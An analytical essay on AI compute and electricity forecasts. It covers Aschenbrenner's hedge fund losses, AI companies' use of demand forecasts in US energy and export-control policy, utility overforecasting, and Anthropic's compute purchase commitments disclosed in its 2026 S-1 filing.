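The fund lost 65 percent in the third quarter of 2026 but was still up 88.5 percent for the year to September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*. It was still up because it had gained 439 percent in the first half. An investor with $100 in the fund on January 1 had $539 at the end of June and about $189 at the end of September. An investor who put in $100 at the end of June had $35 three months later. The Decoder reports that shortly before the collapse, Aschenbrenner had told investors about the 439 percent gain and called on them to put in more.

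His third-quarter letter, dated November 24, is more than 160 pages long. According to Dina's *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (2026), the fund had stopped borrowing and short selling, was hiring a chief risk officer and was temporarily not accepting new money. Aschenbrenner's forecasts had become no more cautious. He expected superintelligence in 2028 and, according to BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026), annualized revenue of more than $1 trillion for the leading AI laboratories by the end of 2027. That is more than eight times the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn of 2026.

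The letter's results stop before October, when AI shares fell again. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* lists what the fund owned on September 30 and how those shares performed afterward. SharonAI fell 58 percent in October, the data-center company IREN 41 percent and Nebius 35 percent. If the fund kept all its SharonAI shares, it lost about $255 million on them that month, or 2.5 percent of a $10 billion fund, but it may have sold them before the price fell. Anthropic, the fund's largest holding, listed in November at $83 a share and a week later traded as low as $73.85.

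In mid-November, Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* reported that Aschenbrenner was talking with banks and investors about borrowing again and raising money in 2027. He had not settled on either plan, and in the letter a few days later he said only that he might borrow again at lower levels.

### What the results say about the forecast

Aschenbrenner bet that AI spending would grow enormously and that share prices did not yet reflect this. The fund's gains up to June 2026 fit that view, and the spending did follow. But share prices can also rise because more investors come to believe a forecast, before anyone knows whether the new data centers will be profitable. Some of the gains may have had other causes. The fund disclosed $459 million of Intel options in early 2025, and Intel's shares later rose after investments by the US government and Nvidia. Borrowing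 also magnified the fund's gains, so its returns are a poor measure of the forecast's accuracy.

The fund's collapse is also a poor measure of the forecast, because an investor who borrows three dollars for each of their own can lose everything in a bad month even if they are right about 2030. Stanciuc argues that heavy borrowing and too few kinds of investment ruined the fund, and that Aschenbrenner may well be right about how much infrastructure AI needs. The large companies' spending plans, which in October were still far above their 2025 level, support this view.

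This defense works less well for the forecast of returns than for the forecast of spending. The July selloff began with doubts about whether AI would earn enough to justify its cost, and Aschenbrenner had written that investment would keep growing only if it did. Falling share prices make the forecast harder to fulfil even if the doubters are wrong. After October, SharonAI would have had to issue about 2.4 times as many new shares as before to raise the same amount.

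### The author's financial interest

Aschenbrenner stood to gain if investors believed the essay, because they would pay more for the shares his fund owned and give him more money to manage. In 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that if markets took AGI fully into account, "you could maybe make 100x." One person Goldman interviewed said that many people agree with Aschenbrenner's arguments but disapprove of raising money on the excitement around AGI. Several of his former OpenAI colleagues saw him as a lucky novice who had repackaged hype for investors.

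In reply, Aschenbrenner's friend Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, imagines him explaining that he is "literally putting my money where my mouth is". A spokesperson for the fund said in 2025 that Aschenbrenner had almost all of his net worth in it. Forecasters who lose money when they are wrong have a reason to be careful, and the promoters of the 100-day doubling mostly lacked that reason.

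Aschenbrenner's own money in the fund is good evidence that he believed the forecast, but it also gave him another reason to persuade people. Someone who only wanted to talk up a share price would also buy before publishing, but would then sell to the people they had convinced. Aschenbrenner kept most of his bets, using borrowed money, until his lenders forced him to sell. That is better explained by overconfidence than by cynicism, and having a large personal stake doesn't correct overconfidence.

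## Compute forecasts in Washington and in electricity planning

Aschenbrenner ended his essay by predicting that the United States government would be running AGI development by 2027 or 2028, much as it had once run the development of the atomic bomb. The government has not gone that far. But AI companies need things that investors can't provide, such as building permits, federal land, limits on foreign competitors and connections to the electricity grid. Since 2024 the companies and their allies have used forecasts of AI's growth to ask for all of these.

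### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission advises Congress on relations with China, and all 12 members voted for the report. It came out five months after Aschenbrenner's essay. The commission asked Congress to let federal agencies sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-center companies, and to provide the money. It also recommended that the Secretary of Defense give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the defense supply system, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others.

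The commissioners did not include a compute forecast in this proposal. Martina and Tong (2024) noted in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative* that the commissioners also gave no specific investment strategies, so a member of Congress could not tell whether the program would cost $10 billion or $1 trillion. The program was still only a proposal when Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners the following February. That November, President Trump also compared his Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project. The mission is a plan to use the Energy Department's supercomputers and data for scientific research, which is much more modest than a race to AGI.

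### Altman's testimony

On May 8, 2025, a Senate committee held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". In *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) repeated most of the argument he had published in February as *Three Observations*, but corrected the doubling time in Moore's law from 18 months to two years. He also moved the claim about super-exponential value, previously a separate observation, to the last sentence of the first one. In its place, he claimed that computers now beat people at a new benchmark within one or two years instead of 20.

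Altman also said OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during Trump's time in office. He concluded, "Infrastructure is destiny, and we need a lot more of it", but didn't say how many gigawatts more. His written testimony gave senators a reason to favor construction in general but made no specific request to Congress. Its clearest request was to foreign governments, which he invited to invest in Stargate in return for help with data centers of their own.

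### How Anthropic arrived at 50 gigawatts

Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (July 2025) estimates that the US AI industry will need at least 50 gigawatts of electric capacity by 2028, about as much as 50 large nuclear reactors produce. The estimate draws on forecasts by the equipment maker Schneider Electric, the research firm SemiAnalysis, the RAND Corporation and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government laboratory that studies energy use.

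| Forecaster | Published | What it covers | Capacity in 2028 (gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider Electric | 2023 | AI data centers worldwide | 14–19 |
| SemiAnalysis | March 2024 | AI computing equipment worldwide, without cooling | About 80, including 56 in the US |
| Berkeley Lab | December 2024 | All US data centers | 74–132 |
| RAND | 2025 | AI worldwide | 117 |

The United States uses almost half of the world's data center electricity. The same share of RAND's 117 gigawatts would be a little over 50, which is close to SemiAnalysis's figure for the US. Anthropic also built up an estimate from the needs of single models. It expected to use a 2-gigawatt data center for one training run in 2027 and a 5-gigawatt one in 2028. If four or five US companies did the same in 2028, they would need 20 to 25 gigawatts for training. Anthropic cited experts who expected that running finished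 models would take at least as much again.

The two methods agree, but they share many assumptions. RAND extrapolated from the production of AI chips, which depends on what AI companies order. The 5-gigawatt figure for a training center came partly from what leading AI developers had said they expected to need, and it matched Anthropic's own plans. Forecasts for 2028 had also risen about sixfold in two years, which suggests that nobody could forecast this quantity well. Anthropic acknowledged that experts disagreed about it.

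Anthropic presented its figure of 50 gigawatts as both a prediction and a requirement. It wrote that the United States was on track to need that much power and had to be ready to supply it to stay at the frontier of AI. If the country builds 20 gigawatts instead, a forecaster would conclude that the prediction was too high, while an official who has accepted the requirement would conclude that the country had fallen behind. Anthropic also pointed out that China had added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in the previous year, compared with several dozen in the United States.

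Anthropic argued that the executive branch could do most of what was needed without new laws. It asked the government to lease federal land for data centers, shorten environmental reviews, help build transmission lines and help utilities connect large customers faster. The government would have the option of requiring some connections for national security. Anthropic also suggested loans and loan guarantees for makers of turbines and grid equipment. Four months earlier, it had proposed a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for AI by 2027 in a submission to the White House.

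### What the government granted

OpenAI had made a similar case to the previous administration. In September 2024 Altman and other AI executives met officials at the White House, which set up a task force on data-center infrastructure the same day. Bloomberg later reported that OpenAI had given the administration a document on the benefits of 5-gigawatt data centers.

President Biden signed the order *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) on January 14, six days before leaving office. In it, he told the Defense and Energy departments to look for at least three sites each on federal land where companies could build leading AI data centers. Construction was to begin by January 1, 2026, and the sites were to reach full capacity by the end of 2027. Biden gave no figure for national demand in his reasons for the order, writing only that AI's needs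 were vast and "set to surge in the years ahead", but the timetable was close to the companies' own forecasts of when they would need the largest data centers.

Biden offered companies land and faster permits but no money. They had to pay market price for the land and the full cost of construction, environmental reviews and new transmission lines. They also had to obtain enough new clean electricity to match their consumption hour by hour.

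The Trump administration kept the measures on land and permits but dropped those on clean power. It asked the public for ideas and, according to the R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*, received more than 10,000 comments, including Anthropic's, which contained the 50-gigawatt target. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, released on July 23, 2025, calls AI the first digital service in modern life to require vastly more electricity generation than the country has. The full text, archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), recommends exempting routine data-center work from lengthy environmental reviews, opening federal land and training more electricians, all of which Anthropic had asked for. But the administration adopted no target in gigawatts, and with so many comments, the overlap doesn't show whose forecast persuaded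 it.

On the same day, Trump signed an order on data-center permits that revoked Biden's order and, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2025), echoed many of the plan's recommendations. The Energy Department later chose four of its own sites for data centers, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. But Plautz and Marshall (2025), in *Trump's AI plan meets a stressed American electric grid*, reported that it was unclear whether the plan would secure enough electricity. Critics warned that the plan's preference for fossil fuels and nuclear power could slow the growth of supply.

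A specific forecast had more influence at the Energy Department. In early July 2025 the department published a study of grid reliability that assumed data centers would need another 50 gigawatts by 2030, roughly the middle of a range of outside estimates. The study concluded that the risk of blackouts could rise a hundredfold if old power plants closed as planned. The Action Plan repeated this conclusion in general terms by calling for an end to the "premature decommissioning" of power plants. In May the department had already ordered a Michigan coal plant to stay open, a week before it was due to close, and it went on renewing the order. By the end of September the plant's owner put the net cost at $80 million, which electricity customers across the region will have to pay.

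### Compute curves and chips for China

DeepSeek's model of January 2025 was apparently so cheap to train that some people concluded US controls on chip exports had failed. Dario Amodei, who had worked on OpenAI's 2018 compute chart and now runs Anthropic, used the same kind of curve to argue the opposite. His *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* gives a hypothetical example in which a $1 million model solves 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent. A discovery that doubles efficiency would let a company reach 40 percent for $5 million. Amodei argued that companies spend the $5 million they save on a better model, because better models are worth so much more.

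Amodei roughly estimated that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, so DeepSeek's cheaper model was on trend. He expected the leading companies to keep buying more chips. He said that building AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. He was certain that several US companies would have that many chips, and said that only well-enforced export controls could keep China from having them too.

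This argument depends on the size of the forecast. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 advanced chips, worth about $1 billion, and Amodei accepted that smugglers could move goods on that scale, but $100 billion worth would be much harder to hide. If the best AI needed only tens of thousands of chips, controls would be nearly useless, so an official who doubts the compute curve has much less reason to support them. Amodei published his prediction of what China might acquire in order to persuade the US government to prevent it. In the terms of the feedback equation, he was trying to make b negative for China.

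Amodei wanted the government to ban sales to China of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that was still legal to export. In April 2025 the government began requiring licenses for the H20, which stopped most sales, but that summer it agreed to grant them in return for a share of the revenue. By January 2026 it was preparing to allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026) quotes Amodei comparing this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Other restrictions have since tightened. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that has required licenses since November 19 for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese customers.

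Amodei runs a company that competes with Chinese laboratories, so he had a commercial interest in the controls as well as a stated concern for national security. Nvidia had a larger commercial interest in opposing them. Both sides accepted that demand for chips would be enormous, and the forecasts that made selling the chips seem dangerous also made it seem very profitable.

### Who read the essays

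Some people close to power read *Situational Awareness*. Ivanka Trump recommended it to her followers in September 2024, when she held no office. When the Institute for Law & AI praises the Action Plan's attention to security at AI laboratories, it cites Aschenbrenner's warning that the laboratories can't protect their models from theft. But officials could have taken the idea from the laboratories themselves, or from a long report on the problem that RAND published days before his essay.

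The evidence is better for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI. The scenario describes AI systems that take over AI research, two rival superpowers and, in one of its two endings, the death of nearly everyone. It rests partly on a compute extrapolation in which the world's stock of AI chips grows tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, and Vance said so in a May 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat. Asked whether the government might have to pause AI development, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

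Two months later the administration published the Action Plan, which is a plan for building faster. Vance had warned against "hand-wringing about safety" in a speech in February 2025, before the scenario existed, and nothing the administration did in the months after he read it suggests that he had changed his mind. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that officials began to reconsider about a year after the speech, and attributes this to a new, more powerful model. That explanation is plausible, because a system that already exists is harder for a vice president to ignore than a forecast.

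The scenario may still have affected policy in a way its authors didn't want. Marcus argues in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that such writing is practically marketing material for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, since anyone who believes AGI is close has a reason to give them money. A reader who worries most about China can also take a story about a dangerous race as advice to win it. In July 2026 the scenario's authors instead proposed an international agreement to delay superintelligence until 2040, which would make their own compute forecast too high if it succeeded. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending the right policy even to an audience that would probably not listen.

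### When computers were going to use half the electricity

Like AI, the Internet was once expected to need many new power plants. In a May 1999 Forbes article, *Dig More Coal — the PCs Are Coming*, Peter Huber and Mark Mills calculated that the Internet already used 8 percent of US electricity, and that all computers and chips, including the factories that made them, used 13 percent. They thought it reasonable to expect that half of the grid would be powering the digital economy within ten years.

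Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Berkeley Lab checked the calculation item by item. Huber and Mills had assumed that a typical personal computer and its accessories drew 1,000 watts, but an ordinary computer and monitor drew about 150. They had made similar errors with other equipment. In December 1999, Koomey and colleagues concluded that the figure for the Internet was at least eight times too high. The group's fuller study in 2001 found that office and network equipment used about 2 percent of US electricity, or 3 percent including telephone networks and equipment manufacturing.

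By then the claim had spread, much like the claim about Internet traffic. Investment analysts repeated it, Mills defended it before a House subcommittee, and George W. Bush used the 8 percent figure in a campaign speech in 2000. Mills had published a longer version of the argument through a group that the coal industry had founded. In 2010, after the ten years were up, data centers used about 2 percent of US electricity.

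Power companies did overbuild in those years. They added more than 200 gigawatts of gas plants in the decade from 2000, and several of the largest builders, including Mirant, NRG and Calpine, went bankrupt. Deregulation and high electricity prices had already given them reasons to build, so it's hard to say that the forecast about computers made much difference. The losses fell mainly on shareholders and lenders, because these companies sold electricity at market prices and had no captive customers.

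Mills has since said that he was early, and data centers have begun to use much more electricity. Berkeley Lab estimated that they used 4.4 percent of US electricity in 2023 and projected that they would use between 6.7 and 12 percent in 2028. Even 12 percent would be about a quarter of the share that Huber and Mills had forecast for almost 20 years earlier.

### From a request to a power plant

Koomey could refute the 1999 claim by measuring computers that people already owned. Today's forecasts are mostly about data centers that don't exist yet, and utilities have to estimate the data centers' demand from requests for power.

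A developer who wants to build a data center asks the local utility for a connection, stating a place, an amount of power and a date. The utility's engineers study which lines and substations it would have to add. Its planners put the request on a list, guess how likely it is to go ahead, and add the expected demand to a forecast for homes and existing businesses. In much of the country the utility passes this forecast to a regional grid operator, which combines it with forecasts from neighboring utilities and adds a reserve for hot days and breakdowns. State regulators then decide which plants and lines the utility may build.

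A data center takes about two years to build. According to Anthropic, connecting a new power plant to the grid typically takes four to six years, and new transmission lines have taken more than ten years on average since 2005. Power companies therefore often have to commit to new plants and lines before their customers do.

A regulated utility borrows to build a plant and recovers the cost, plus an approved profit, from its customers over 30 years or more. The profit is a percentage of what the utility has invested, so it earns more by building more, as long as regulators accept its demand forecast. Its managers therefore have little reason to question a long list of requests for power, although regulators are supposed to do so.

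Developers have their own reasons to request more electricity than they need. Until recently a request cost very little, and a place in the queue could be valuable. Some developers requested connections in several states and planned to build wherever they could get power first. Others had no tenant and hoped to sell the land once it came with a promise of electricity.

Suppose a company wants to build one 1-gigawatt data center and files requests with four utilities. Each utility sees a plausible customer but not the other three requests. If all four count the request in full, the national forecast includes 4 gigawatts of demand, and with a 15 percent reserve the utilities will plan 4.6 gigawatts of power plants. If each utility gives the request an even chance and counts half of it, the total is still 2 gigawatts, twice the real demand. To get the total right, each would have to count a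 quarter of the request, and it would need to know about the other three to do that.

The 1-gigawatt request may itself be too large. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, found that data centers used about half the power they had requested. At that rate, the four requests totaling 4 gigawatts would lead to about half a gigawatt of demand.

### How much of the demand is real

The consulting firm Grid Strategies adds up the forecasts that US utilities and grid operators submit to federal regulators. In 2022 the utilities and operators expected peak demand to grow by about 24 gigawatts over the next five years. By November 2025 they expected it to grow by 166 gigawatts by 2030, with data centers accounting for about 90. Grid Strategies thought the data center figure was probably too high, because market analysts who followed the supply of chips and equipment expected about 65.

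In 2025, London Economics checked the utilities' forecasts another way, by comparing the number of chips the new US data centers would need with the number the world's factories were likely to make. For the forecasts to be right, the US would have to buy more than 90 percent of those chips, although its share of world demand was below half. Like Odlyzko's calculation about Internet users and their modems, this check requires no inside information about any single project.

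Requests for power far exceed even the forecasts. By late 2025 large customers, most of them data centers, had asked ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, for more than 200 gigawatts. The state's record demand was 85.5 gigawatts.

Supply has grown too. US power companies added 53 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, the most since 2002, at the height of the gas boom. Most of it was solar panels and batteries, which can't supply their full rated power around the clock. PJM, the grid that serves 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois, has the world's largest cluster of data centers. Its demand peaked at about 160 gigawatts in the summer of 2025, still a little below its 2006 record. PJM was planning for demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, about 30 of them from data centers, but almost all of that growth was still to come.

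The best evidence of how many requests are serious comes from Ohio. AEP Ohio, which serves the area around Columbus, stopped accepting new data centers in 2023 because it had more requests than it could handle. Since July 2025, under rules the state regulator approved, a new data center above 25 megawatts has had to pay for at least 85 percent of the power it says it needs, even if it uses less, for up to 12 years. It must also show that it can afford this, and pay a fee if it cancels. The requests on AEP Ohio's list then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13.

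Some of the missing 17 gigawatts may have been real projects whose developers went to states with easier terms or decided to generate their own power. But the projects had been part of the case for new lines in Ohio, and they disappeared when the developers had to commit money to them.

Texas passed a law in June 2025 that deals with duplicate requests more directly. Customers asking for 75 megawatts or more must pay at least $100,000 for a connection study, show that they control the site, and tell the utility whether they have made a similar request elsewhere in the state. They don't have to disclose requests in other states, such as Ohio or Georgia, so the law would reveal only some of the four requests in the example.

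### Who pays if the data centers don't come

Georgia's regulators approved about 10 gigawatts of new capacity for Georgia Power in December 2025, mostly to serve data centers. Construction will cost more than $16 billion. The commission's staff estimated that customers would pay $50 billion to $60 billion over the coming decades, including interest and the company's profit. The staff had warned earlier that many of the expected data centers might never appear and that household bills could then rise by $20 a month or more. Georgia Power replied that large customers would pay enough to lower everyone else's bills, which is possible if those customers arrive and stay.

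A contract like Ohio's reduces this risk but leaves much of it in place. Suppose a utility spends $3 billion on a power plant and lines for one data center, and has to collect $300 million a year for 30 years, or $9 billion in total. If the data center never opens and pays nothing, the utility's 2 million other customers will each pay an extra $150 a year. If the data center has signed a contract to pay at least 85 percent of the annual amount for 12 years, it owes $255 million a year even if it never opens. That comes to about $3.1 billion, or about a third of the total, and the other customers must cover the rest unless the utility finds another use for the plant. The contract is also worth little if the company that signed it has gone bankrupt, so some utilities ask for collateral.

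Many data centers are waiting for electricity in 2026, so a utility that builds a plant for a customer who disappears may well find another customer. Fiber companies in the 1990s were in a different position, because laying more fiber didn't necessarily lead people to send more data. Power plants would stand idle only if something else, such as money or chips, ran short before electricity did, and in that case plants in many places would probably stand idle at once.

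Electricity customers can also pay for data centers that are only forecast. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants to be available in a future year, and it bases the amount it buys on a demand forecast that includes data centers still under development. The price rose from $29 per megawatt per day for the year beginning in June 2024 to $270 for the next year, and to $333, the maximum under PJM's rules, for the year beginning in June 2027. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $23 billion of the cost of three auctions to existing and expected data centers. Homes and businesses pay most of that, and they will not get the money back if some of the expected data centers never open.

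High prices are meant to attract new power plants, so the system is partly working as intended. But they also create opposition to data centers, and if a forecast leads a utility to build, its other customers may respond by opposing the next project.

Anthropic has responded by promising to cover the electricity price increases that its data centers cause for consumers. It identifies two sources of these increases: the cost of new lines and substations, and the higher market price caused by extra demand. The first is fairly easy to calculate. The second requires estimating what the price would have been without Anthropic's data centers, while dozens of other companies are adding demand to the same grid. In the same announcement, Anthropic repeated that the US AI industry would need at least 50 gigawatts, but changed the date from 2028 to "over the next several years".

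### The International Energy Agency's outlook

A forecaster can avoid much of the inflation by asking what can be built as well as what people say they want. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments, did this in its November 2026 outlook. The agency expects the world's data centers to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for about three-quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026) reports that they used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, so consumption would grow by about 16 percent a year.

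A terawatt-hour measures energy used over time, while a gigawatt measures power at one moment. Using 1,000 terawatt-hours over the 8,760 hours of a year takes an average of 114 gigawatts. Capacity has to be larger than that because data centers seldom run everything at full power. Berkeley Lab assumed that US data centers would draw half of their capacity on average. If the same were true worldwide, the world would need about 230 gigawatts of capacity.

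The agency sees grid connection delays and shortages of memory, power equipment and chip-packaging factories, rather than a lack of customers, as the likely limits on growth before 2030. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, developers have planned far more data centers than the grid can now support, and the agency expects that some will never be built. Its forecast for all the world's data centers is less than a quarter of what Aschenbrenner expected AI alone to need in the same year.

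## Anthropic's compute purchases ahead of demand

In Ohio, more than half of the requested power disappeared from the utility's list when developers had to commit money. By November 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had backed its forecasts by signing contracts worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That equals 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate.

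A signed contract affects construction more directly than a forecast does, because a supplier can borrow against the contract, buy chips and start building. The compute will then exist whether or not customers use it.

### What Anthropic told investors in 2023

In April 2023 the news site TechCrunch reported on a document that Anthropic, then two years old, had prepared for investors. The company hoped to raise as much as $5 billion over two years. It was planning a model called Claude-Next, which it expected to be ten times as capable as the best AI of the day and to cost $1 billion over the following 18 months. Anthropic's revenue for all of 2023 was $41 million, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026).

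Training would take about 10^25 arithmetic operations, on clusters of tens of thousands of chips. Anthropic described this as several orders of magnitude more than the largest existing models had used. It was about 30 times what GPT-3 had used, but only about half of what Epoch AI later estimated for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a few weeks before the report.

Anthropic also argued that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". If so, investors who waited for sales to show which companies had won would be too late to back a new one. The same argument applied to Anthropic's competitors and their investors, so each company's spending became a reason for the others to spend more.

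By the end of October 2023, Amazon had agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic and Google up to $2 billion. The total of up to $6 billion was more than the $5 billion Anthropic had hoped for. Both investors rented out compute.

It's too early to judge the prediction, which was about models that come after 2026. But being in the leading group has not protected Anthropic from competition within it. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links the company's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 to a period when its models compared less well with competitors' in practical use.

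### Ordering before demand is known

In February 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel why the company was buying less compute than his forecasts of AI's abilities might seem to justify. Because data centers are slow to build, Anthropic has to order capacity before it knows how much its customers will want. Its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, and at that rate would reach around $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. But a company that ordered compute on that assumption could go bankrupt if revenue grew only fivefold a year, or if the growth came a year late.

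Suppose a firm expects revenue of 100 next year and contracts for compute costing 50. If revenue is only 30, the firm is short by 20 before paying staff or any other expense. A more cautious firm might order compute costing 15, enough to serve customers worth 30. It would cover its compute bill if revenue were 30, but if demand turned out to be 100, it would have to turn away customers worth 70.

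| Compute ordered | Demand | Revenue | Left after paying for compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 50 | 30 | 30 | −20 |
| 15 | 100 | 30 | 15 |
| 15 | 30 | 30 | 15 |

Compared with the smaller order, the larger one gains 35 if demand is high and loses 35 if demand is low. It is better on average only if high demand is more likely than not.

The customers that the cautious firm turned away may also go to a competitor and stay there. If the firm loses another 20 in later years as a result, the larger order is better on average when the chance of high demand is above 39 percent (35 divided by 90). Anthropic's 2023 argument implies that a firm that falls behind may never catch up, which would make the later loss larger. A firm that accepts this argument will order more compute than one that doesn't, given the same evidence about demand.

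The average outcome is a poor guide for a firm that would not survive the bad one. A firm with 100 in the bank, however, can lose 20 and carry on. If investors believe a forecast of high demand and supply that 100, they make the larger order possible, even though demand has not changed.

### Revenue and computing costs

Until October 2026, outsiders knew Anthropic's finances mostly from leaks and from figures the company chose to announce. On October 26, the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. It added third-quarter results in an amendment on November 2.

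Anthropic states in its filing that developing and running its best models depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Mowshowitz thinks the core of the business plan is to use AI to develop better AI, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its competitors if it fails at this. Under that plan, compute improves the models, the models help build their successors, and customers pay for the results.

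Revenue has grown as this plan requires, from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Costs also rose, but much more slowly. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. That quarter it made an operating profit of $974 million, the first in the six quarters covered by the October filing.

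Most of the spending was for models that customers could not yet use. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, while developing future models cost about four times as much. A company that stopped developing new models could be extremely profitable until its customers found something better.

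Existing customers accounted for much of the growth. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the number of customers spending more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900 in the year to September 2026.

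Anthropic's revenue grew 47 percent in the third quarter, to $17 billion, after growing 144 percent in the second (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The company also returned to an operating loss, of $567 million. It attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of compute rented under short-term agreements, at much higher prices than under its multiyear contracts, and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations.

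The short-term rentals show that ordering too little compute is expensive. If the same compute had been 12 percent cheaper, Anthropic would have broken even despite the donations. Some of this compute may have gone to research instead of customers, so the $5 billion does not measure unmet demand. But Anthropic would have had no reason to pay extra for more compute if it already had idle data centers.

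### What Anthropic has promised to pay

A purchase commitment is a contract to pay for future computing capacity, often whether or not the buyer uses it. Journalists reading Anthropic's filings got very different totals for these commitments because they counted different contracts.

| Total | Reported by | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| At least $475 billion | Kahn, October | Purchases from cloud companies |
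| $542–567 billion | Forlini, October | $417 billion of deals starting in 2026 or 2027, plus $125–150 billion of capacity starting between 2028 and 2031 |
| $630 billion | Tully, October | Seven agreements for cloud services and leased equipment |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn, October | Cloud purchases plus leases of chips |
| $895.4 billion | Rijo, November | Purchase commitments and leases of all kinds, including those signed after September 30 |

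Chip leases account for the difference of up to $275 billion between Kahn's two figures. The November total is higher partly because it includes recent agreements. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud service alone rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the two filings. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), the November total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments, which would bring the sum to more than $1 trillion.

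Anthropic can cancel some of these contracts, but Tully found that about 70 percent of the $630 billion, or $441 billion, was non-cancellable. Anthropic would owe that money even if it didn't use the capacity.

Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than it has. Kahn reports that in June they were committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, roughly one-fortieth of the $441 billion. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use. That flexibility let customers increase their spending ninefold in a year, but much of the revenue comes under contracts that also let them cut back or leave with little or no notice.

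Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that it must add customers and "expand revenue rapidly" to pay for the commitments. It also warned that it expected growth to slow and might have to cut prices. Companies list risks in filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the terms of the contracts are better evidence than the warnings. But some of these risks had already affected Anthropic's results. Between the second and third quarters, lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million.

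To make its revenue more predictable, Anthropic has been offering discounts to business customers that sign multiyear contracts with a minimum spend. These contracts commit customers to spending they might otherwise only forecast.

Anthropic is also taking over from its suppliers the risk of being left with unused chips. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, partners provide the land, buildings and power for data centers, while Anthropic leases or buys the chips to put in them. Tully puts chips and other computing equipment at about 80 percent of a data center's cost. Anthropic expects the plan to be cheaper in the long run than renting from cloud companies. But when a customer leaves a cloud company, the cloud company has to find someone else to use the chips. Under Anthropic Direct, Anthropic will have to find other users for any chips it no longer needs.

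### Suppliers that own shares

Several of Anthropic's suppliers are also its investors. In April 2026 the company agreed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years, for up to 5 gigawatts of compute. According to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026), Amazon invested $5 billion at the same time, with an option to invest up to $20 billion more. Amazon's investment could therefore equal 5 to 25 percent of the order.

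The proportion was higher in an earlier deal. *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists investments of up to $5 billion from Microsoft and up to $10 billion from Nvidia in November 2025, alongside Anthropic's commitment to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud service. These investments could cover half the cost of that purchase.

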